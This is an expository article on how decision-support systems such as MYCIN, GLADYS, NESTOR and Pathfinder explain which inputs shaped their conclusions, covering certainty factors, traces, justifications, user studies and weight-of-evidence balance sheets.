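# How decision-support systems explain which inputs influenced their conclusions

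## What an explanation facility is

A decision-support system is a program that gives advice but leaves the decision to a person. It might produce a diagnosis for a patient, a credit score for a loan application or a suggested repair for a vibrating machine. The explanation facility is the part of the system that shows the user why it reached its conclusion. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, argue that users without one cannot spot bad advice and have little reason to follow advice that is sound.

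Users can mean several things when they ask "why". Often they want to know which findings in this case (the symptoms, the test results, the entries on the form) did most to produce the conclusion. An answer would rank the findings by their influence. MYCIN, which Lacave and Diez describe as the first expert system with a real explanation capability, could answer a wide range of questions about its own reasoning, but it could not provide this ranking.

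### MYCIN and its rules

Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford, began building MYCIN in the early 1970s with colleagues from medicine and computer science. The program advised physicians on which antibiotics to give and was named after the suffix many of those drugs share. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about the project, describes the poor prescribing that motivated it. In one community hospital, a panel of experts reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antibiotics and judged only 13% of the decisions rational.

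Part of the difficulty is that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism for certain, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. The physician has to choose a drug using the same early evidence that MYCIN used: the organism's shape, its reaction to the Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups), whether it grows without oxygen, and the patient's history.

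MYCIN stored its medical knowledge in if-then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. A typical rule was that if the organism is gram-negative and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria*. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which rules to try by working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked their conditions one by one. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the engine tried the rules that could establish it. If no rule could, the program asked the physician. For laboratory results, it asked the physician first and used rules only if the physician did not know.

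Every medical question on the screen therefore had a rule behind it, and the explanation facility grew out of that fact.

### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so each of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 (the conclusion is certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, the program printed "strongly suggestive evidence" for factors of .8 or more, "suggestive evidence" for those from .4 up to .8, and "weakly suggestive evidence" for those below .4. Physicians could also attach a certainty to their own answers.

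The program used simple arithmetic to carry these numbers along the chain of rules. Suppose a rule of strength .8 has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. The program takes the lowest, .6, as the certainty that all three conditions are true, and multiplies it by the rule's strength to give the conclusion a certainty of .6 × .8 = .48.

Two rules may also support the same conclusion. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a man whose two neighbours each telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. One neighbour is a practical joker, whose call supports the conclusion that the alarm is ringing with strength .5. The other is more reliable, and that call has strength .9. The program adds the two numbers and subtracts their product, giving .5 + .9 − .45 = .95. Each new piece of support closes a fraction of the remaining gap to 1, equal to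 its own strength.

### Asking WHY and HOW

The explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team noticed that an English version of the rule would give a physician at least part of the reason for a question, so they wrote a translator. In 1973 Anthony Gorry of MIT argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction in terms a physician could understand and correct. RULE showed only one rule, without the chain of reasoning around it. Randall Davis, who had joined the project by then, replaced it with WHY and added a second command, HOW. A later survey of physicians supported the team's hunch that explanation mattered to them.

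Both commands read from a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the question the program asked to reach it or the rules it tried, including which succeeded and why the others failed. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, that goal became a branch underneath. In one published example, the top goal is to identify the organism. The goal below it is to determine the organism's category, and the goal below that is to determine whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

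*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) includes a session that follows this branch. After fourteen questions, the program had established that the organism was a gram-negative rod and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. When the program next asked whether the infection was hospital-acquired, the physician typed WHY.

The program first restated the query in full to show how it had interpreted the word. It then displayed a message that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 037 in two parts. The first part listed the conditions the program had already established, which were the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement. The second gave the condition still open, that the patient had *not* acquired the infection in hospital. If this was true, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism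 belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gave weak support (.1) to a different organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

When the user entered WHY a second time, the program moved up one level of the tree and explained that the category mattered because it would help identify the organism through Rule 003, which has a strength of .9.

HOW went down the tree instead. The program numbered every statement in its replies, so the physician could type HOW 1.3 to ask how it had concluded that the organism was facultative. It cited Rule 027, which had given .8 to facultative and .2 to anaerobic (growing without oxygen). HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, reached the bottom of the tree, so the program displayed "You said so" and cited question 11. A physician who doubted the advice could therefore trace an error to an answer they had typed earlier.

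### Trace, justification and influence ranking

WHY and HOW produce a trace, an account of the steps the program took. Even a complete and correct trace can fail to explain to the user why the program took those steps.

An explanation may lack a justification, which is a reason drawn from knowledge of the subject for believing that a step is sound. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule bars the drug tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could print the rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Some rules, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, hardly need a justification. Rules that rest on a causal process do need one, and Clancey found that physicians often could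 not say why a rule they followed was correct.

Later systems tried to supply what was missing. William Swartout's XPLAIN, for example, generated an advice program from a causal model of the domain and used a record of that derivation to produce explanations. Another line of work separated the explanation from the reasoning. Its premise, as Lacave and Diez describe it, is that people explaining a solution skip some steps and sometimes add arguments that they didn't use to find it. This may do no harm in teaching. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, which still works as a memory aid even though research has discredited it. It is more worrying for someone checking a program's advice, because a justification can be medically sound but misreport how the program reached its advice.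 An explanation is called faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, whether the output is right or wrong.

An influence ranking orders the findings by how much each one changed the conclusion. It fits Lacave and Diez's classification, in which one purpose of an explanation is to show how each finding affects the conclusion, alone or together with others. A ranking gives no medical reasons and need not list any steps. For example, it might show that the patient's age counted most against prescribing tetracycline without explaining that the drug can discolor a child's developing teeth.

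The numbers in MYCIN's trace do not directly rank the rules by influence. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program was asked how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*, and it listed three rules with a running certainty beside each: .47 after Rule 021, .55 after Rule 084 and .74 after Rule 003. The total rises by .08 at Rule 084 and by .19 at Rule 003, but these increases depend on the order of the rules, because each rule can add only a fraction of the difference between the current total and 1. By the combining formula, Rule 084 had a strength of about .15 and Rule 003 about .42. If Rule 003 had come before Rule 084, it would have added .22 and Rule 084 only .05, with the same final total of .74. Clancey points out that MYCIN tried its rules simply in the order people had typed them in.

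Dividing a conclusion fairly among rules would still not show how much each finding contributed, because one finding can work through many rules and can also block others. When a user asked how the program had used an organism's oxygen requirement, it listed three rules that had used the finding (including Rules 003 and 084), five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had not succeeded. The list was accurate, but it could not be combined into a figure for how much the oxygen requirement had influenced the conclusion.

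The same trouble appears inside a single rule. Clancey found that a causal rule usually centres on one piece of evidence, which he called its key factor, and that the other conditions screen out irrelevant cases or set limits. In one rule, the key factor is a certain skin rash, which is taken as a sign of *Neisseria* provided that the patient does not have leukaemia, which could cause the rash by itself. MYCIN stored and printed both conditions in the same form, without marking which was the key factor.

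In principle, a MYCIN user could have ranked the inputs by influence by hand. The CHANGE command let users go back to a question and answer it differently, so a physician could have changed one answer to "unknown", noted the conclusion's new certainty, restored the answer and moved on to the next. The published accounts of the explanation facility describe no command that did this automatically.

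### Terms for measuring influence

The procedure with CHANGE contains the main elements of any influence ranking. A finding is an item of evidence about the case. The conclusion is the output the user wants explained, such as a diagnosis with its certainty. A finding's influence is how much it changed the conclusion, and measuring that change requires a baseline to compare the actual case with.

The choice of baseline can change an input's measured influence from none to all. In the earlier rule, the three conditions had certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. If the middle condition had been fully certain, the conclusion would still have come out at .48, because only the lowest of the three counts. Against that baseline, the physician's doubt about the middle condition had no influence. If the physician had instead answered "unknown" for that condition, the program would have ignored the rule, and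 the whole .48 would have been lost. Both results are correct, so users cannot tell what a ranking of inputs measures unless it states its baseline.

Most measures of influence use probabilities. The prior probability of a conclusion is its probability before accounting for the findings, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Odds compare the chances for a conclusion with the chances against it. A probability of 10% means one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9.

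Shortliffe described a certainty factor as a degree of belief, but a physician might well have read .8 as an 80% chance. The designers had physicians enter certainties as whole numbers from −10 to 10, partly to discourage the comparison with probability. Heckerman later showed that a certainty factor makes better sense as a *change* in belief. On his interpretation, a rule of strength .8 multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 5. If a disease has a prior probability of 10%, the rule raises its odds from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of about 36%. If the prior is 50%, the same rule raises it to 83%. In both cases the program would print "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". The logarithm of the odds multiplier is called the weight of evidence, and it is well suited to ranking. Clancey adds that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules also reflected how important it was not to overlook a diagnosis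 when choosing treatment, so a high number could mean strong evidence, a dangerous disease, or some of each.

### From rules to learned models

Certainty factors eventually fell out of favor because they treated each rule as self-contained. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands died in the Chernobyl disaster should together raise our belief a good deal, but much less once we learn that all three came from the same telephone interview. The certainty-factor model gives the same result either way, so it counts the one interview three times.

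Belief networks, which are diagrams of the probabilistic links between findings and their causes, can take the shared source into account. They also let a physician state how often a disease produces a symptom, which Heckerman reports is easier to judge than how often a patient with the symptom has the disease. Shortliffe himself came to see the networks' merits, concluding with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that they overcome many of the older model's limitations.

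With learned models, developers stopped writing down the medical or financial knowledge. Instead, they fit a formula with many adjustable numbers, sometimes millions, to a large set of past cases. The model's arithmetic can still be traced, but no physician or loan officer could read the result, and there is no rule like Rule 037 to translate into English. A ranking of the inputs is therefore far more attractive than it was in MYCIN's day.

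Language models, which learn to predict text, now also give advice and can write fluent reasons for it on request. These reasons can look much like a MYCIN explanation, but MYCIN printed the rule it had used, while a language model generates its reasons as more text, the same way it generated the advice. The stated reasons therefore may not match what led to the advice.

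## Finding out what users need to have explained

Traces, justifications and influence rankings are suited to different questions, and each takes work to build. Developers therefore need to find out what their users will ask before choosing which to build. The MYCIN team started by asking whether physicians cared about explanations at all.

### What physicians asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands a physician might make of a computer consultant. The physicians marked how far they agreed with each, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

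Physicians gave their highest average rating, 1.42, to the demand that a system explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions. Access at any time and place averaged 1.14, and a system's understanding of its own medical knowledge averaged 0.99. Physicians cared less about a system imitating their thought processes (0.64) or taking little effort to learn (0.35). On average they disagreed that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45), and they disagreed most strongly that it should become the standard for acceptable practice (−0.80).

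The physicians rated each demand separately and never had to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better, so these scores do not show that they would trade accuracy for explanation. They rejected infallibility as a condition of use, which is reasonable, since no human colleague is infallible. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless concluded that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. That may be true, but the survey recorded only what physicians said they wanted, not whether they accepted or rejected a program in practice.

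The sample has weaknesses too. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians whom the researchers had written to, a response rate of 41%. People who choose to attend such a course probably like computers more than most, and the registrants did expect more benefit from them than the second group did. On the 15 demands, however, the subgroups of physicians hardly differed, so self-selection is probably not why explanation ranked first. It is more worrying that 88 people never replied and that nearly all the respondents had some tie to one medical center or to academic medicine. Teach and Shortliffe say in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a markedly different result elsewhere, but it is safer to rely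 on their footnote, where they concede that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country.

For someone building an explanation facility, the survey's main limitation is the vague wording of its top-rated item. A physician who strongly agreed that systems should "explain" their decisions might have wanted the rules, the medical reasons or the findings that mattered most. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four purposes of explanations in a consultation system: helping developers find errors, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them what they do not know. One explanation will not always serve all four. A developer looking for an error needs an exact account of what the program did, but that account may not persuade users if it makes the program look bad.

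### Why a conclusion surprises its user

Another way to find out what users need explained is to look at when they ask. Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, describe INSITE, a program that explains the conclusions of belief networks. They suggest that users ask for an explanation when a conclusion surprises them, and they give four possible causes of the surprise. An influence ranking addresses some of these causes much better than others.

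When a user has too many findings to combine in their head, a ranking helps most because it identifies the few that most influenced the system's conclusion and lets the user concentrate on those.

The findings may conflict, and their combined effect may surprise the user. A ranking can make this clear if it shows the direction of each finding's influence as well as its size. Suppose that a fever and a cough both suggest pneumonia, while a clear chest X-ray is strong evidence against it. A list that ranked the X-ray as most influential without showing its direction could lead a physician to think that it supported the diagnosis. INSITE separated the findings that contributed to a result from those that conflicted with it.

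The user may also not see the chain of reasoning from a finding to the conclusion. A ranking does not show this chain and may add to the confusion. In one of MYCIN's rules, for example, treatment with steroids is evidence that *E. coli* or certain other bacteria are causing a patient's meningitis. A ranking that put steroids at the top would puzzle anyone who did not know that steroids weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it. This user needs the intermediate steps, and INSITE could display the chains and describe them in text.

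Finally, the user may disagree with the developers about what the findings imply. A ranking of the inputs can show where they disagree. For example, a physician who thinks the patient's age should hardly matter can see that it counted heavily. But to decide who is right, the physician needs the medical reason for that weight or the data behind it, and with a learned model there may be no reason on record.

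In user studies by Maruf and colleagues, participants generally preferred contrastive explanations, which address why the system predicted one outcome and not another. They found these especially valuable when the prediction differed from what they expected. If a physician expected influenza and the system concluded pneumonia, a fever that supports both diagnoses equally cannot explain the choice between them, even if it greatly raised the probability of pneumonia. The developer should therefore rank findings by how far each one favored pneumonia over influenza.

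People may need an explanation even when a conclusion doesn't surprise them. If the system and the physician make the same mistake, the conclusion looks normal to the physician, who then doesn't ask for an explanation.

### What MYCIN's traces taught students

By 1979 Clancey could test how well a trace helps someone who wants to learn, because he had built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules. GUIDON described a sick patient to a medical student, let the student request more information and propose causes, and compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's.

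In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey (1979) explains why he did not simply give students the original program. MYCIN was a "passive" teacher, in that students could uncover all its lines of reasoning only by asking an exhaustive series of questions. It also kept no record of what they already knew, and there was far too much to read. Of about 450 rules, roughly a fifth typically contributed a conclusion in any one case, and hundreds more failed because some condition was not met.

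GUIDON could select what to discuss, but it still depended on the contents of the rules. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes an exchange he calls pivotal. A student proposed that *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing an infection and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON answered that an age of 34 was not evidence for *Neisseria*. But one of MYCIN's rules named *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion from the rule, and GUIDON marked a reasonable answer wrong.

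The student had claimed that this patient's age was evidence for this organism. To evaluate that claim, GUIDON needed a record of whether age was the rule's key factor or only a screening condition, but MYCIN's rules did not mark the difference. For example, another rule concludes that *Diplococcus* may be the cause if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition in that rule only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

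Students also learned little from the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation the program asked about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, and then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A physician groups questions around a suspected disease, but MYCIN's questions followed the order of its rules. WHY could correctly report which rule had prompted a question, but the order followed no plan that a student could learn. Clancey concluded that a teaching program needed three further kinds of knowledge: the justification of each rule, the classes into which diseases and findings fall, and the strategy for choosing what to consider next. He rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written out separately, and needed many hours with the original rule authors to recover what they had meant.

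The same traces worked well for the program's developers. Clancey (2019) recalled that the team used MYCIN's explanation system every day to refine its models. Gilbert (1989) wrote more generally in *Explanation and dialogue* that edited traces help with debugging but have limited value for most users. A developer who knows the rules can use a trace to find the faulty one, but a student wants to learn to solve cases without the program.

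A program that contains the causal knowledge students need must also have a way to select how much of it to present. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that rated each concept's complexity and asked users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. It selected concepts rated between the user's level and a few points above it, and kept very important ones whatever their rating. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program gave two steps: the gland raises calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the extra calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asked about the bone breakdown got an answer about particular cells and a signalling molecule.

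### Which explanations users find convincing

Clancey's experience suggests that users who see a trace still want reasons. Ye and Johnson (1995) tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for those steps, and an account of its strategy. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes to the system the most.

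The result is evidence about persuasion from a small group in a laboratory, and it does not show that the auditors got better at telling good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expect it to hold in other fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields would also find it hardest to notice an unfaithful justification. None of the three types of explanation ranked inputs by influence, so the experiment did not test whether a list of the main findings would have done as well.

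The explanations people choose to read may also differ from the ones that convince them. In the 2008 review *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, Darlington reports from other studies that experts tend to prefer a trace of the rules after the system has reached its conclusion. They use explanations to resolve disagreements, verify advice and explore alternative diagnoses. Novices use them more for learning and want justifications and definitions of terms, including while they are still entering data. An expert checking advice already knows most of the medical reasons and needs to see what the system did with the particular case.

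### When two rankings disagree

Modern systems often do supply influence rankings, but two methods of computing influence can give different rankings for the same prediction, a problem MYCIN's users never had. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked clinicians how much such disagreement mattered to them.

Researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in Australia. Half had more than 20 years' experience, and none had used an AI decision-support tool. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs would trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Beside each prediction were two lists of the three most influential factors, each produced by a different method. For one patient, the first method ranked first the vital sign that later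 triggered the alarm, and the second left it out. For another patient, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

The discrepancies did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the alert itself was accurate. Twelve of the 14 treated an explanation as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said staff were responsible for finding out what was wrong even if the explanation was poor. Three participants pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision, although three also warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

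This is sensible at the bedside, where the next step is to examine the patient whichever list is right. It is weaker evidence that disagreement between rankings is harmless, because both scenarios used correct predictions. If a loose sensor caused a false alarm, a clinician might rely on the ranking to recognize the cause, and a ranking that left out the sensor reading would do harm. The clinicians were also looking at a desktop prototype, with no patient waiting, and the researchers had recruited them through existing contacts and referrals.

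More worryingly, twelve participants said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a ranking because it fitted their own "ground truth". When two rankings disagree, users may choose the one that matches what they already believe, whether or not it describes the model's behavior correctly.

The interviews also showed that the need for explanation varies with the task and the user's seniority. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, while telling pneumonia apart from a similar lung disease needs more. Participants expected junior staff to use explanations more than senior staff, and wanted explanations to be short and optional. Several were unimpressed by factors they could not act on. A long hospital stay, for instance, raises a patient's risk and may deserve a high ranking, but it does not help intensive-care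 staff, who already know about that risk and would rather see how blood pressure or breathing rate has changed in recent hours.

### Listing who will ask

A development team can turn this evidence into a short procedure that begins with listing everyone who will want an explanation, including people who never use the system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that during development these are mainly researchers, data scientists and subject experts, but that managers, customers and others who want proof of compliance join them after release. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends grouping these people by their goals, since people with different job titles may want the same thing and one person may hold several roles. A junior doctor, for example, may need to act on an alert now and learn from it later.

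The team then writes down what each person has to decide, and the question they would ask about an actual case. An existing set of questions can help. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes one that grew out of interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM and covers six topics, starting with the system's input. Only then does the team choose the type of explanation. For most systems the list will include at least these four people:

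| Who asks | What they must decide | What they ask | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user of the advice, such as a physician or loan officer | Whether to follow the advice in this case | Which findings counted most, for and against? | An influence ranking with directions, plus a justification for any unfamiliar link |
| A developer | What to correct | Where did this error come from? | A trace of the rules; for a learned model, rankings compared across many cases |
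| An auditor of the system | Whether it is fit for use | What does it rely on in general, and should it? | Rankings across many cases, with the baseline stated and evidence that they are faithful |
| The person affected, such as a patient or loan applicant | Whether to accept the outcome, contest it or change something | Why did this happen to me, and what would change it? | The main reasons in plain words, plus the changes that would alter the outcome |

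Several of these people may need the same evidence in different forms. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically want to inspect each input's contribution in technical terms, while patients need an accessible account that does not alarm them. An auditor cannot judge the evidence without also knowing whether the explanation comes from the model that made the decision or from a second, simpler model that imitates it, though a physician in a hurry may not care. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* includes this question.

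An influence ranking alone is most likely to be inadequate for the person affected by the decision. *GFGE* (2026) separates the question of why an outcome occurred from the question of what could change it, and different inputs can matter for each. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant gets 580. Compared with the average applicant, a short time in their present job lowered their score by 40 points and a large credit-card balance lowered it by 25. The job has the larger influence, but they cannot lengthen their employment this month. Paying the balance down to the average would raise their score to 605, which is enough to qualify. In the studies by Maruf and colleagues, participants with this kind of goal thought particularly well of explanations that described how to change the outcome. Laws that require lenders to give reasons may impose further requirements.

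Before building the system, the team can test its choices with a paper mock-up. The team shows each type of user a real case with a draft explanation and asks what they would do next and why. If a loan officer reads the ranking of factors and asks what one of them has to do with repayment, they need a justification as well as the ranking. If an intensive-care nurse sees "length of stay" in the ranking and has no use for it, the ranking may be correct, but it has not helped them decide anything.

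## Ranking findings that count independently

To rank findings, a system needs a score for each one. Scores are easiest to compute and explain when the findings are independent, so that the score of one does not depend on which others are present. The standard measure for this case, weight of evidence, comes from wartime codebreaking.

### Weight of evidence

Alan Turing developed the measure in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had to judge guesses about German naval messages by combining many weak clues. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant, described the work in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979).

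Turing wanted to know by what factor a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Bayes's theorem gives the answer. The probability of a disease given a finding is P(disease) × P(finding | disease) / P(finding), where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of *no* disease given the finding has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the denominator and leaves:

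posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor. If a finding is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, it multiplies the odds of the disease by nine, whatever the odds were before.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Turing named the unit for base-10 logarithms the ban, after Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their weights. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A weight of +10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten, +3 roughly doubles them and −3 roughly halves them. I. J. Good thought a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence a person could perceive.

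Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weights of the findings. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) illustrates the weights with a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time. With the loaded die, a six is twice as likely, which is worth about +3 decibans, and any other number is four fifths as likely, which is worth about −1. If six throws produce two sixes, the evidence for the loaded die is about 6 − 4 = 2 decibans.

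We can add the weights because the throws are independent once we know which die is on the table, a property statisticians call conditional independence. If we don't know which die it is, the throws are not independent, since a six on the first throw makes it more likely that the die is loaded and therefore that the next throw is a six. A positive test and a symptom may often occur together in a clinic only because one disease produces both. Their weights still add if the test is positive equally often in people with and without the symptom, both among those who have the disease and among those who don't.

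Good argues that the weight of a finding should depend only on how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and that the weights of separate findings should add. Apart from the choice of unit, only the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities meets both requirements. Good objects to ranking findings by how many percentage points each adds to the probability of the hypothesis, which may seem more natural, because a rise from 50% to 75% would then count the same as a rise from 75% to 100%, although the first triples the odds and the second requires proof.

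### An example patient

Suppose 10% of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease. A test for it is positive in 90% of the sick and 10% of the others. A symptom occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the others. The disease mostly affects older people, so only 20% of the sick are young, compared with 60% of the others. The three findings are independent within each group. A young patient arrives with the symptom and tests positive.

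| Item | Among the sick | Among the others | Multiplies odds by | Decibans for | Decibans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) | | | | | 9.5 |
| Positive test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9.5 | |
| Symptom | 80% | 20% | 4 | 6.0 | |
| Young age | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | | 4.8 |
| Total | | | | 15.5 | 14.3 |

The evidence for the disease exceeds the evidence against it by 1.2 decibans. Multiplying directly gives odds of 1/9 × 9 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, which is a probability of 57.1%.

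This layout, an evidence balance sheet, ranks the test first and the symptom second, and lists young age as evidence against the disease. It also shows why the diagnosis remains so uncertain after a positive result on a fairly good test. The result only offsets the low prior, so without the other findings the patient would have an even chance of being sick.

The prior needs its own line because the same findings can justify different conclusions in different places. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the sheet would start from zero and the posterior would be 92.3%, with the three weights unchanged. Choosing the prior can be difficult. In Good's legal example, an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if we regard them as a random person in the world than if we know they live in the village where the crime took place. Developers should also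 check that the weights still hold in the new setting. If the specialist clinic's other patients mostly have diseases that cause the same symptom, the symptom's weight will be much less than 6.0 there.

Each line compares the patient with the same patient when that item is unknown. The program has to store "unknown" and "absent" differently. The symptom contributes nothing if nobody asked about it, but −6.0 if the patient definitely does not have it, because only 20% of the sick lack it, compared with 80% of the others. The same calculation gives −9.5 for a negative test and +3.0 for being older.

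The weights also don't depend on the order in which the user enters the findings, unlike the running totals in MYCIN's trace. Changes in percentage points depend heavily on the order. If the test comes first, then the symptom, then age, the probability goes from 10% to 50% to 80% to 57.1%, so the patient's youth appears to lower it by 22.9 points. If age comes first, it lowers the probability by only 6.4 points, from 10% to 3.6%. On the balance sheet, age counts 4.8 decibans against the diagnosis in both cases.

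The drawback is that people do not naturally think in log-odds. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) reports an experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion on the phrases people choose to describe a change in probability. Their choices depended more on the difference between the two probabilities than on the ratio of the odds. A physician who reads "+6.0" beside the symptom may therefore expect the same jump in probability for every patient, although its size depends on the prior, as it does with MYCIN's certainty factors. The balance sheet should show the prior and posterior as percentages, so that the user can see how much the weights changed the probability.

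### GLADYS and the balance sheet

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones proposed the balance sheet for medical advice in 1984. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes it as placing the evidence that supports a diagnosis on one side and the evidence that contradicts it on the other. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones intended it for systems that treat findings as independent given the diagnosis, or that link them in a simple tree.

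Their own system was GLADYS, the Glasgow Diagnostic System for Dyspepsia. Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)*, use "dyspepsia" broadly, for any non-acute stomach or bowel symptoms. These complaints are common. Much of the evidence comes from the patient's answers to questions, so there are many small items to combine. A balance sheet suits this kind of evidence because a doctor can quickly see whether one strong answer or many weak ones produced the result. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), say these sheets are clear because the weights are added together.

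A developer can also print the items without the total and leave the physician to reach a conclusion.

### Choosing the rival diagnosis

The example patient's sheet compares having the disease with not having it, but physicians often have to choose between two diseases that could both explain what they see. NESTOR, which Gregory Cooper built in 1984, had a command for each comparison. "Critique" compared one diagnosis with all the alternatives. "Compare" took a single alternative named by the user and showed how each finding changed the relative probability of the two diagnoses. NESTOR could also describe in English the causal links between the findings and a diagnosis.

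The formula for a comparison with one rival is almost the same as before. The finding's probability under the rival diagnosis replaces its probability under "no disease":

weight for A over B = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(finding | A) / P(finding | B) ]

Suppose another 10% of patients at the clinic have a second disease, and nobody has both. The second disease also causes the symptom in 80% of its patients, but their ages and test results are like those of everyone else without the first disease. The remaining 80% of patients have the symptom only 12.5% of the time, which keeps the rate among all patients without the first disease at 20%. The numbers on the original sheet all stay the same.

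When the physician compares the two diseases, however, the symptom contributes nothing, because it is equally common in both. The test still contributes +9.5 and young age −4.8, so age replaces the symptom in second place and the symptom drops to last. Because the priors are also equal, only the test and the patient's age affect the odds. The test multiplies them by nine and age divides them by three, which makes the first disease three times as probable as the second.

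Both rankings are correct, but only the second helps a physician choose between the two diseases. The rival disease is part of the baseline, so the screen should name that disease.

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, showed this kind of comparison graphically to surgical pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. The cases were hard, and Henrion and colleagues report that experts had to change as many as half of the diagnoses made in community hospitals. The pathologist selected two diseases, or two groups of diseases, and a tissue feature. For each possible appearance of that feature, Pathfinder drew a bar whose length was proportional to the weight of evidence for one disease or group over the other.

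The pathologist could therefore see how much evidence a feature would provide before looking for it. In the example clinic, a physician choosing what to check next would see bars of +9.5 and −9.5 for the two possible test results, and no bar for the symptom if the question was which of the two diseases the patient had.

Pathfinder covered about 60 diseases, which makes roughly 1,770 possible pairs. No screen can show a ranking for every pair, so the designer has to choose a default pair. The two most probable diagnoses are a sensible choice, provided the physician can substitute another disease, since the one they most want to rule out may be rare but dangerous.

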